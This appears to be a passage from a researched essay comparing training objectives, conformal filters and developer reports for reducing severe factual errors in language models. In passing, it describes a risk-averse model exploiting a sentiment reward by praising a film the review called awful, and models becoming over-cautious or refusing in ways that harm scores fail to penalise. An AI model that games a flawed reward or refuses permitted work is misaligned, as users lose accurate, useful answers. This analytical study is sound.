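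Reward rose both on average and on the hardest prompts, and the only visible downside was a 4–5% rise in perplexity. These figures come from single training runs, but GPT-2 also did better on the hardest film-review prompts across three runs.

The risk-averse models' higher average reward is odd, because ordinary RLHF tries to maximize average reward, apart from its penalty for drifting from the original model. Perhaps the ordinary models needed more training. The risk-averse models may also have drifted further, which would fit their higher perplexity. Chaudhary and colleagues attribute the perplexity to more aggressive adjustments. When they trained GPT-2 on the worst 20% of film reviews instead of the worst 40%, average reward rose from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

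The "hardest prompts" are the most negative or toxic ones. The results therefore show better average behaviour on these prompts, but not how bad the worst completions were. A rare, terrible answer to an ordinary prompt could go unnoticed.

One example suggests that a tail objective can backfire when the reward is wrong. The prompt was part of a review in which the writer called a film awful and its plot stupid, and it broke off at "The acting". The risk-averse model continued with "was fantastic and I loved". This scored well because the reward measured positive sentiment, not whether the review made sense. Training on the tail pushes hardest for high scores on prompts like this one, where they are least appropriate. Chaudhary and colleagues did not focus on answering questions, and none of their scores measured truth.

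### One model with adjustable caution

In Chaudhary and colleagues' method, the developer fixes α before training. Liu and colleagues train a single model that takes α as an input, so a hospital could choose a stricter setting than a creative writing service. Training maximizes

the average, over prompts x and risk levels α, of CVaR_α(G)

where G is an answer's reward minus the penalty for drifting from the original model.

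At each step, the training program draws eight prompts and gives each a risk level of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The model writes 32 answers to each prompt. A small second network predicts the threshold η for that prompt and risk level, and each answer then gets the value

η − max(η − G, 0)/α

Answers above the threshold all get the same value, η, while those below it get η minus 1/α points for every point they fall short. Training makes higher-valued answers more likely. It also moves the threshold up if too few answers fall below it and down if too many do. The risk level acts through added weights that make up about 1% of the 70-million-parameter model. The threshold applies to answers to one prompt, so the method targets the worst answers to each prompt.

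The tests covered film reviews, toxic web text and harmful requests. For each prompt, Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers and averaged the lowest scores. The table shows results on harmful requests for the 70-million-parameter model, where a higher score means less harm. The average of the worst 80% of scores is the closest available measure to an ordinary average. The middle two rows use Chaudhary and colleagues' method at a fixed level.

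| Model | Worst 20% of answers | Worst 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Original model, with the risk level described in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
| Trained on the worst 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained on the worst 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Adjustable model, set to match each column | 8.54 | 9.19 |

Training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% greatly improved the worst outputs and slightly improved the broader average. The adjustable model did about as well as separately trained ones, but describing the risk level in the prompt did not work as well as training. When Liu and colleagues relaxed the setting from 0.16 to 0.46, the score for the worst 20% of answers fell from 8.55 to 6.12.

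On film reviews, training on the worst 10% instead of the worst 90% raised the score for the worst 20% of answers from 0.29 to 0.66 but lowered the score for the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79.

However, at least one of these figures must be wrong. Film-review scores are probabilities, so none can exceed 1. A model that averages 0.29 over its worst 20% of answers can therefore average at most 0.82 over its worst 80%, but the figure given is 0.89.

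The differences between model sizes are also too uniform for scores that vary by about 0.2 between training runs. On harmful requests, the tables give 28 scores at each of two sizes, covering the original model, the prompted model and the five fixed-risk models. All 28 are exactly 0.05 higher with 2.8 billion parameters than with 70 million. The 20 scores for fixed-risk versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are all 0.11 or 0.12 higher than with 70 million. Until someone reproduces them, the results for larger models are weak evidence that the method scales.

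The harm score also doesn't measure helpfulness. A model that refused every request would probably score well, so even the figures for the worst 80% don't show what users lose when the model becomes more cautious. Liu and colleagues don't offer a rule for choosing α. They say the choice usually depends on regulation or on comparing several values.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a similar control for factual answers by letting the user set the risk of error above which the model abstains. Unlike a CVaR setting, which depends on how low an error's reward is, this setting depends on how likely the error is.

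### Training on the worst-performing group

Another approach sorts questions into groups and tries to improve whichever group has the lowest average. This is called group distributionally robust optimization. The goal is to maximize

the minimum over groups g of the average reward in group g

In practice, training gives more weight to groups where the model is doing badly and shifts that weight as they improve.

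*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested this on MATH, a set of competition problems. After ordinary training with GRPO, the model solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group on a single attempt. A simple version of the group method raised this to 37.7%, but its weight became concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that corrected for noisy estimates spread its weight over about 24 groups and reached 39.6%. These figures don't show whether overall accuracy rose or fell, and extra training on some groups may lower accuracy on others.

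To target severe errors, a method that trains on the worst group has to define that group as the one with the highest average harm. Suppose a model answers 70% of film trivia questions and 99% of dosage questions correctly. If the worst group is the one with the lowest accuracy, training would concentrate on trivia. If a wrong dose has a harm score of 100 and a wrong film fact has a score of 1, the average harm per question is 1.0 for dosage and 0.3 for trivia, so training would concentrate on dosage. These harm scores have to come from outside the method.

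Grouping questions makes sampling easier. A developer who knows that dosage questions are dangerous can sample plenty of them without waiting for one of the model's rare overdose recommendations. But the method still averages within each group, so it can miss a small set of dangerous questions in a group that the model mostly answers well. It also depends on developers identifying the right groups.

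### Training on failures that people look for

Adversarial training means finding inputs that make a model fail and then training the model on them. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tested this on a filter for a story-writing model. The filter had to reject any continuation in which someone got injured. Contractors looked for continuations with injuries that the filter would let through, sometimes using a software tool, and the researchers trained the filter on the examples the contractors found.

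Afterwards, the contractors took 26 minutes to find a failure with the tool, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. Average performance on ordinary text did not measurably decline. This is an improvement, but people could still find a failure in under an hour. Search time also does not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use, and the failures were violent text, not false statements.

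A factual version would use trick questions. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to summarize a nonexistent bank's annual report, where the training answer says that no such report can be found. Allaf and Ozcan's orthodontic questions with invented protocols would suit this training, since they caused most of the severe errors in that audit. Shi and colleagues' results with unanswerable maths problems suggest that this training can carry over to other subjects.

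Developers can also collect a model's failures automatically, but this tends to select questions with wrong answer keys. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, explains that a right answer marked against a wrong key looks like a failure. Training on that question then teaches the model the key's wrong answer.

Wrong answer keys become a bigger problem as models improve. Suppose 1% of the answer keys are wrong. If the model makes errors on 2% of questions, about a third of its apparent failures are correct answers, and that share rises to 91% if it makes errors on only 0.1%.

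Training on CVaR has the same weakness, because the lowest scores in a batch include the scoring model's mistakes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) distinguishes the proxy reward, which developers learn from people's preferences, from the gold reward, which represents what people actually want. The two are likely to differ most on rare kinds of answer, because the preference data contain few examples of them. A tail objective may train mostly on the scoring model's mistakes, which an average would dilute with many ordinary scores.

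### If the reward already measured severity

A strong objection to all tail objectives is that if the reward penalized every error in proportion to its harm, the average reward would already reflect the full harm of severe errors.

Models A and B from the earlier example show this. In 10,000 answers each, A made 500 errors, five of them severe, and B made 200, 20 of them severe. If a severe error is weighted 1,000 times as heavily as a minor one, A has the lower average loss, so CVaR isn't needed to favour it.

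Even with correct penalties, a tail objective can rank the more harmful model as better. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a minor error and 1,000 for a severe one. Over 10,000 answers, one model makes a minor error in every answer, for a total penalty of 10,000. Another makes five severe errors and no others, for a total of 5,000. CVaR at 0.1% averages the penalties of the worst ten answers, which gives 1 for the first model and 500 for the second. It therefore ranks the first model as better, although that model does twice as much harm. If many small harms never add up to one grave harm, then the penalty for a minor error shouldn't be a thousandth of the penalty for a severe one, and the right response is to change the penalties.

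The objection therefore holds when the penalties are right and the aim is to minimize total harm. It is weaker when applied to real rewards, which may rank errors correctly but understate the differences between them. In RLHF, a serious error and a lethal one could each lose almost every comparison with a good answer, so those comparisons would give little information about how much worse the lethal one is.

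Suppose the reward gives a severe error a cost of only 5, although the true figure is 1,000.

| Measure, with severe errors undervalued | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 520 | 280 | B |
| Average cost, worst 0.1% of answers | 3.0 | 5.0 | A |
| Average cost, worst 1% | 1.2 | 1.8 | A |
| Average cost, worst 5% | 1.04 | 0.56 | B |

Comparing averages now leads to the wrong model, while comparing CVaR leads to the right one if it covers a small enough fraction of the worst outputs. At 5%, minor errors again outweigh the severe ones. The strictest level Liu and colleagues used in training was 10%, which would be far too broad for errors this rare. If the reward gave both kinds of error the same score, as a right-or-wrong check does, CVaR would treat them the same at any fraction.

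Once the best threshold in the trial-threshold formula is known, maximizing CVaR is the same as maximizing the average of an adjusted reward. This reward stops rising at the threshold and multiplies every shortfall below it by 1/α. A tail objective therefore rescores answers automatically. This is useful to a developer who trusts the order of the scores but not their size, while a developer with reliable estimates of harm would do better to put them in the reward.

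### When severe errors stop appearing in training

Even a perfect reward can directly correct only the answers the model produces during training. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that as training makes bad outputs rarer, it has fewer samples of them to correct.

If a model makes a severe error once in 10,000 answers, a training step with 256 answers has a 97% chance of containing none. When one does appear, a correct penalty of 1,000 should cause a very large adjustment to the model, but Che and colleagues showed that GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. Severe errors then influence training less than they should, even though the average reward counts them in full.

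CVaR doesn't solve this problem, because it also relies on the answers the model happens to give. It also discards most of them. With 32 answers to a prompt and α at 10%, it keeps only about three, which will usually be ordinary poor answers. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on the error in the signal that trains their threshold. This limit is proportional to 1/α², so moving from the worst 10% to the worst 0.1% raises it 10,000-fold for the same number of answers.

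Zhao and colleagues instead train a second model to produce the first model's bad outputs. Its target is

σ(y) ∝ p(y) × e^(−βr(y))

where p(y) is the first model's probability of giving answer y, r(y) is the reward, and β controls how strongly the target favours low rewards. Suppose a bad answer has a probability of 0.1% and a reward of −5, and all other answers have a reward of 5. With β at 1, the bad answer makes up 96% of the target. Training reduces the probability of answers drawn this way and continues to maximize average reward on the first model's own answers.

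In a small demonstration, Zhao and colleagues had a model add two tokens to the words "This man is a". There were few enough possible continuations that they could calculate the exact probability of an offensive one. Ordinary training reduced this probability quickly at first, then only slightly. The new method kept reducing it, to a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

Zhao and colleagues also trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial prompts. An output counted as bad if its reward was below a very low cutoff. At low rates of bad output, the new method gave a better combination of average performance and safety than ordinary training. The new method's second model roughly doubles the computation per step, so they gave the method half as many updates to keep the comparison fair.

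Losing those updates can hurt performance. When a weaker drift penalty left more room for improvement, ordinary training with the full number of updates did much better. Zhao and colleagues expect their method to overtake it with enough computation, but they have not shown this. They also warn that a well-trained model may fail too rarely for the second model to learn from its failures. The method may therefore be hardest to use on the models that developers now release.

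### Errors that people struggle to notice

No published study appears to test CVaR training on false statements in text. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest experiment, which trained models to answer questions about images and gave larger penalties for errors that people find hard to detect. The experiment used a weighted average rather than a tail objective, so it is close to what the objection recommends.

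To set the weights, Pang and colleagues asked volunteers whether claims about images were true. Five people judged each claim, with 20 seconds to answer. If someone describes a cloudy sky as clear, almost everyone notices. If someone calls a boat wooden, the picture may not settle the matter. The reward is

R = 1 for a right answer, and −λw/p for a wrong one

where w is the share of volunteers who misjudged the claim, and p is the share of training questions that have such ratings. The multiplier λ rises when the weighted error rate is above a chosen limit and falls when it is below. Pang and colleagues also leave out the usual division by the standard deviation, which would cancel the weights.

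They compared this reward with one for accuracy alone. Each table cell gives the accuracy with the accuracy-only reward first and with the weighted reward second.

| Model | All questions | Hard-to-notice errors | Obvious errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 70.0% → 72.8% | 44.5% → 54.2% | 76.6% → 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 77.8% → 78.3% | 58.9% → 64.7% | 82.6% → 82.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 77.3% → 79.0% | 56.8% → 65.1% | 80.6% → 82.0% |

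Accuracy rose by six to ten points on the questions with hard-to-notice errors and by about one point or less on those with obvious errors. But the overall figures imply that accuracy fell on examples with no false claim, which make up a third of the dataset. If the test questions had the same mix as the whole dataset, the drop was roughly three points for the two larger models, which may have started rejecting too many true statements. On the two Qwen models, a fixed weight λ gave overall accuracy less than a point higher but did worse on hard-to-notice errors.

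The experiment also shows that ordinary training can change the mix of errors. Training LLaVA on accuracy alone cut its error rate by 58% on questions about obvious errors but by only 36% on questions about hard-to-notice ones, so hard-to-notice errors made up a larger share of those that remained. In a separate test, ten people looked for false statements in descriptions without knowing which model had written each one. They found 70% of the false statements in the original LLaVA model's descriptions and a higher share in descriptions by the model trained with the weighted reward.

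An error's severity depends only partly on how hard it is to notice. In one of Pang and colleagues' examples, the model mistakes a beanie for a beret, which is easy to miss but unlikely to cause harm. Misreading a decimal point on a medicine label could be just as easy to miss and far more harmful, but this reward would weight the two errors equally if the same number of volunteers overlooked each one.

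## Filters that bound severe errors after training

Training can make severe errors rarer, but it doesn't show how many remain. A filter leaves the model unchanged but can put a limit on these errors by withholding or trimming answers that look risky. Researchers set the filter's cutoff on held-out data. Most filters with a guarantee rely on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that limits how often such a cutoff will fail on new cases, without assumptions about how the model works.

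### Removing claims until the rest are true

In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, removes those with low scores and joins the rest into a revised answer. Their most promising score comes from asking the model the same question five more times and counting how many of those five answers support the claim.

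To set the cutoff, people label each claim in the answers to n held-out questions as true or false. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest cutoff that removes every false claim. They sort these n cutoffs from lowest to highest and use the one at position

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

where α is the share of answers that may still contain a false claim.

Suppose there are nine held-out questions and α is 20%. Claims score from 0 to 100, and the nine answers need cutoffs of 5, 12, 20, 31, 38, 44, 52, 60 and 85. Here k is 8, so the filter removes every claim that scores 60 or less.

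A new question of the same kind would also need some cutoff. Among the ten questions, its cutoff is equally likely to have any rank, so there is an 80% chance that it is one of the lowest eight. In that case, a cutoff of 60 is high enough. This holds even if the scores are poor, but poor scores raise the cutoff, so the filter deletes more true claims.

The table applies this cutoff to an answer about an invented drug.

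| Claim | Score | True? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It lowers blood pressure | 96 | Yes | Kept |
| People usually take it once a day | 81 | Yes | Kept |
| The maximum daily dose is 400 mg | 64 | No, it is 40 mg | Kept |
| It is dangerous in pregnancy | 55 | Yes | Removed |
| It went on sale in 1987 | 30 | No | Removed |

The filter has removed a harmless wrong date and a vital warning but kept a dose that is ten times too high. This doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantee limits the per-answer hallucination rate and counts every false claim equally.

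The same proof could limit severe errors if people marked only the dangerous false claims. Most held-out answers would then need no cutoff, so the filter would usually delete less. But strict limits require many labelled answers. Position k exists only if the number of labelled answers, n, is at least 1/α − 1, so a 5% limit needs 19, a 0.1% limit needs 999, and a limit of one in a million needs 999,999. With fewer, the filter has to remove everything to satisfy the guarantee.

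### How much the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed around half of the claims. The share rose by about 15 percentage points for both general questions and maths problems. The filter removed about a quarter of the claims for the general questions and about a tenth for the maths problems.

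An empty answer counts as correct under this guarantee, so *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also measured how many answers still contained something after filtering. At strict targets, many were empty or too vague to be useful. The paper also found that a small model that scores claims by checking them against a reference text did as well as much larger language models, with about a thirtieth of the computation per call of gpt-oss-20b.

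Deleting claims can also change the meaning of those that remain. If the filter removes "for adults only" from an answer about a dose, the dose may still be accurate but dangerous for a child. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a filter that preserves the logical links between claims, but this requires knowing which claims depend on which. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) instead proposes sampling whole answers whose claims score well, and reports that this gives more useful answers than deletion. For medical summaries, *CARE* (2026) flags omissions as well as possible hallucinations, though long records still need a lot of human review.

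### Limiting the harm in the tail

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, limit CVaR instead of the share of answers with an error. For each held-out prompt, the model writes many answers. A program scores them for harm, and people rate the same answers. The researchers then try a cutoff, discard the answers that the program scores above it, and record the worst human rating among the rest. They choose the loosest cutoff for which it and every stricter one satisfy

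estimated CVaR + 1.645 × standard error ≤ the chosen limit

The second term is a margin for sampling error, which gives about 95% confidence when there are many prompts. In use, the model either writes answers until one scores below the cutoff or declines to answer. The researchers record the worst rating for each prompt, so a harmful answer counts even if the model gives it only occasionally.

They tested this on toxic text, using 10,000 prompts with 40 answers each from Llama 2 7B, and set the cutoff on 60% of the prompts. On the rest, the method kept the average toxicity of the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of cases within limits of 0.15 to 0.35, on a scale from 0 to 1. An existing toxicity model replaced the human raters, and a deliberately biased copy of it served as the program.

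The filter requires extra sampling. If 5% of the answers to a prompt pass the cutoff, the model needs 20 attempts on average. It needed fewer attempts as the program's scores agreed more closely with the "human" ones.

As in training, the worst 10% of cases is too broad a group for controlling rare severe errors. If one case in 1,000 has the maximum harm of 1, such cases add only 0.01 to the group's average harm, so a filter could meet a limit of 0.15 on that average without removing any of them. A limit on the worst 0.1% would need many more rated answers.

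A developer can also apply a tail limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every question. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) tests several system prompts on held-out questions, calculates an upper bound on the harm from each, and rejects any whose bound exceeds the limit. The developer then picks the most helpful of the rest.

A chatbot test of the method compared 20 system prompts on 3,500 questions. The limit required at least 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score of no more than 0.05. The prompt with the best average helpfulness broke this limit on new questions, and one of its answers suggested sabotaging a roller coaster with a bomb. The prompt that the method selected stayed within the limit. Choosing it required generating 70,000 answers in advance, but the chatbot needs no extra computation for each answer in use.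 This limit doesn't restrict how toxic the worst 7.5% of answers can be, but the method can also limit CVaR, which would include them.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, replace the fixed cutoff with one that moves after every answer, generally tightening after harmful answers and loosening after safe ones. Even if an adversary chooses the questions, CVaR over T answers exceeds the limit by at most an amount proportional to 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many answers. In tests on toxic text from Llama 3.2-3B, the method kept the average of the worst 15% close to its limit, whereas a fixed cutoff was much stricter than necessary.

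The moving cutoff needs a harm rating after every answer. A program can rate toxicity immediately, but a wrong dose may go unnoticed for months or never be discovered. The guarantee also applies to the whole record of answers rather than to each answer, so severe errors can reach users before the cutoff tightens.

These tail tests all measured toxicity. *Unsupervised Conformal Inference* (2025) describes a filter for factual errors that keeps an answer if it is similar to the model's other answers to the same question. The cutoff is set so that the worst discarded answers are more severe than the worst kept ones by a chosen margin, but this doesn't cap how severe the kept answers can be.

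For medical diagnosis, *Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (2026) uses severity weights fixed in advance. The penalty for leaving a disease off the list of possibilities is larger if the disease is severe, but the penalty for a wrong main diagnosis is always the same.

### Where the guarantee runs out

These guarantees apply to a population of questions, not to each question. Suppose 5% of questions are medical, and that after filtering, 92% of non-medical answers are free of false claims but only 52% of medical answers are. The overall figure is 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds even though almost half the medical answers contain a false claim. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), Cherian and colleagues extended conformal factuality in 2024 to cover subgroups of prompts. A hospital could use this to set a separate guarantee for dosage questions, if it had enough labelled examples.

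A filter can also meet a limit on errors across all questions while a high share of the answers it releases are wrong. In a simulation in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), a filter with a 10% limit released wrong answers to 4.2% of all questions, but 14.7% of the answers it released were wrong. Someone who receives an answer probably cares more about the second figure.

The results also depend on which questions are held out. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions in half, set the cutoff on one half and tested it on the other. The share of fully correct answers matched the target on average, but its standard deviation across splits was about nine points.

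A fixed cutoff can fail completely when the filter is used on data that differs from the held-out data. Kotte (2026) applied cutoffs from one dataset to another in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, and 14 of 16 transfers exceeded the error limit. Chen, Chen and colleagues replaced some true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of fully correct answers dropped well below the target. Adding similar false claims to the held-out data restored the guarantee but left many more answers empty.

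Zollo and colleagues offer a way to correct the bound when the mix of questions changes but the right answers don't. They tested it on questions written to provoke harmful replies, where the ordinary bound on median toxicity was slightly too low. The corrected bound held, but it was about 19 times the true value, and a bound on the tail would probably be looser still.

The guarantee also depends on accurate labels. Human ratings determine the cutoff, so a poor machine score makes the filter wasteful but doesn't break the guarantee. However, severe errors that the raters miss don't count towards the limit. Replacing the raters with a judge model adds the judge's mistakes. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) limits these by first comparing the judge with human labels. When the judge is uncertain, it searches the web, and if that doesn't help, it passes the case to a person.

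### Filtering compared with training

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, compared filtering answers after training with penalising errors during training. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B on maths problems with different rewards and a strict limit on the length of each answer. They then added the filter to the copy trained with a right-or-wrong reward, aiming for wrong answers on at most 6.5% of all problems. The filter withholds an answer when its least probable tokens are too improbable. Omni-MATH is a harder set of problems that the models did not train on.

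| Method | DAPO, right | DAPO, wrong | Omni-MATH, right | Omni-MATH, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 41.4% | 18.9% | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| Right-or-wrong reward, then filter | 33.9% | 7.1% | 16.7% | 5.8% |
| Error penalty of 1 | 29.4% | 10.2% | 25.0% | 19.7% |
| Error penalty of 1, with an option to abstain | 33.4% | 18.2% | 20.0% | 21.0% |

On DAPO, the filtered model gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than either model trained with a penalty. On Omni-MATH, the filter withheld 43% of the right answers, and about a quarter of the answers it released were still wrong. The filtered model does better there than the model trained with a penalty of 1 only if the harm from a wrong answer is at least 0.6 times the benefit of a right one, which seems a safe assumption in medicine.

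The length limit probably favoured the filter. The model trained with a penalty of 1 often avoided errors by running out of space. It ran out on 58% of DAPO problems, compared with 36% for the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. The penalty results come from single training runs, and nobody graded the errors by severity. Still, the experiment supports using training to make a model more capable and a filter to decide when it should answer.

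A developer can make a filter stricter without retraining the model, and can use many of these methods on a model that is available only through a company's servers. But a filter can't replace a wrong dose with the right one or add a missing warning, while training can teach the model to do both if the data contain the facts.

Mohri and Hashimoto's score misses a wrong dose that the model gives every time, as does the safeguard of answering twice. Correcting the training data could fix the error, and a filter that checks claims against an outside source could catch it.

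Training also reduces how much a filter has to withhold. Kotte gives the minimum share of answers that any filter must withhold to bring an error rate of μ down to α among the answers it releases:

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

If 24% of a model's answers are wrong, even a perfect filter must withhold at least 15.6% of all answers to bring the error rate among the rest down to 10%. If training first cut the model's error rate to 15%, that minimum would fall to 5.6%.

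A filter that targets only severe errors could withhold very few answers. Model B, in the earlier example, made 20 severe errors in 10,000 answers, so a perfect filter could reduce them to two by withholding 18 answers. A more realistic filter that caught the same 18 but also wrongly flagged 1% of the other answers would withhold about 118. That could be acceptable, but the filter needs a score that recognizes severe errors, and none of these studies has tested such a score on false statements in ordinary use.

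Retraining a model changes its answers, so the guarantee for the old cutoff no longer holds. A developer who updates a model every month and wants a 0.1% limit on severe errors would need at least 999 newly labelled answers each time.

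## Error records from systems in use

Records from systems in use reflect the questions people really ask more closely than benchmarks and filters, which depend on questions that researchers choose. Developers measure error rates on samples of users' conversations, but these rates usually reveal little about harm. Courts and doctors record errors that did harm, but nobody knows how many harmless uses there were for each one.

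### Major errors in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) comes closer than most developers' reports to measuring severity. OpenAI gave several models prompts that resembled real ChatGPT traffic, and a judge model with web access checked the answers for major and minor factual errors. The card reports the share of claims with an error of either kind and the share of answers with at least one major error.

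The values come from the card's chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Wrong claims | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer | Wrong claims per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | about 101 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | about 63 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | about 112 |
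| GPT-5 Thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | about 34 |

GPT-5's fast version replaced GPT-4o, and GPT-5 Thinking replaced o3. In both cases, the per-claim error rate fell, and the share of answers with a major error fell further. For GPT-5 Thinking, the drops were 65% and 78% respectively. It made only slightly fewer correct claims per answer than o3, so the improvement did not come mainly from making fewer claims.

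Wrong claims and answers with major errors both became less common, but answers with major errors fell faster. o3 gave one answer with a major error for every five wrong claims, and GPT-5 Thinking gave one for every seven. Either a smaller share of the remaining errors were major, or the major ones were concentrated in fewer answers. The published figures don't show which.

The figures also depend on the judge model. When people checked the claims independently, they agreed with the judge 75% of the time about whether a claim was true. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the judge tended to catch more real errors than the people did. The check did not test whether the judge had correctly sorted major errors from minor ones. "Major" is also a broad category, and the figures don't measure errors that occur once in 100,000 answers.

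The size of the improvement depends heavily on the questions, so a developer could truthfully report very different figures for the same change of model. On production prompts, GPT-5 Thinking's per-claim error rate was about 65% lower than o3's. On two public sets of open-ended questions, it made over 80% fewer factual errors. On SimpleQA without web access, its share of wrong answers was 40%, compared with 46% for o3, a reduction of only 13%.

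### How the measures changed by GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI kept measuring errors in later releases but changed the prompts it used and the errors it counted. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, still used representative prompts and counted major errors per answer. *Introducing GPT-5.4* used prompts where users had flagged a factual error, and counted answers with any error. *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) did the same. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped the per-claim rate and added a measure of whether the model repeats the error the user flagged.

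| Model | Compared with | Prompts | Wrong claims | Answers with an error | Which errors count per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | o3 | Representative | −65% | −78% | Major |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Representative | −47% | −34% | Major |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | User-flagged | −33% | −18% | Any |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | −23% | −3% | Any |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Not reported | "Substantially fewer" errors | Any |

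Where the table has both figures, they moved in the same direction but by very different amounts, and the gap is widest for GPT-5.5. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.5 makes more claims per answer than GPT-5.4, so each answer has more chances to contain an error.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that GPT-5.4 makes 20 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, independently of one another. About 64% of its answers then contain an error. If GPT-5.5 gets 23% fewer claims wrong but makes 25 claims per answer, about 62% of its answers contain one. Someone who reads a whole answer is hardly any safer, although each sentence is more reliable. (The card's wording is that claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct". Taken literally, that is possible only if GPT-5.4 got no more than 81% of its claims right, so OpenAI probably means 23% fewer wrong claims.)

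The GPT-5.2 row is the least certain because its sources differ. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* gives per-claim error rates of 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and reports major errors in 8.8% and 5.8% of their answers, respectively. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* puts the drop in answers with errors at 30%, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* reports as a fall from 8.8% to 6.2%. The system card makes a weaker claim, that GPT-5.2 Thinking is on par with its predecessors or slightly better.

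Joining these results into one long trend would be a mistake. According to AIgazine, GPT-5 Thinking had a per-claim rate of 1.1% and a major error in 7.3% of answers in the December 2025 chart. OpenAI's figures four months earlier were 4.5% and 4.8%. The per-claim rate fell by about three-quarters while the share of answers with a major error rose by about half, although both sets of figures are for GPT-5 Thinking. The prompts, the judge or the version of the model must have changed, and any of these changes can apparently affect the figures as much as a new release.

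According to the same source, both error rates rose from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.1 Thinking, from 1.1% to 1.5% of claims and from 7.3% to 8.8% of answers.

The switch to counting any error matters most for severe errors. A new model that halved its minor errors and doubled its major ones would probably score better on this measure, but the measure OpenAI used for GPT-5 would have shown the increase in major errors.

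A test set built from conversations that users flagged will also contain few of the plausible errors that nobody questions, because people can only flag errors they notice. It also disadvantages the models whose mistakes went into it. If two models each get 10% of questions wrong, but different ones, the second will look far better on a set built from the first model's errors, although the two are equally accurate. The measure of repeated errors that OpenAI introduced with Astra is especially prone to this bias. OpenAI warns that the set is meant to capture cases prone to hallucination and that its rates don't describe ordinary use.

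In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say that Astra's system card does not always properly explain OpenAI's tests. OpenAI's launch post gives Astra's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and users may not get that level.

### High-stakes prompts

In May 2026, OpenAI began to report errors separately for difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* (2026) reports that the new model made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on these prompts than GPT-5.3 Instant, the previous default model in ChatGPT. On conversations that users had flagged, inaccurate claims fell by 37.3%.

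OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) defines the error rate as the percentage of claims with a factual error, so the number of wrong claims a user sees also depends on how much the model writes. On HealthBench Professional, a separate test of clinical questions, GPT-5.5 Instant's answers were 21% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's. If its answers to the high-stakes prompts were also 21% longer and made 21% more claims, a 52.5% lower error rate would mean about 42% fewer wrong claims per answer.

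"High-stakes" describes the question, not the error, so a wrong form number in a tax answer counts as much as a wrong filing deadline. The result is still relevant because severe errors are probably more common on these questions than on others. It also makes it less likely that the average improved only on trivia. But it doesn't show that the worst errors in medicine or law fell by half, and it includes none of the severity scales used to grade clinical errors.

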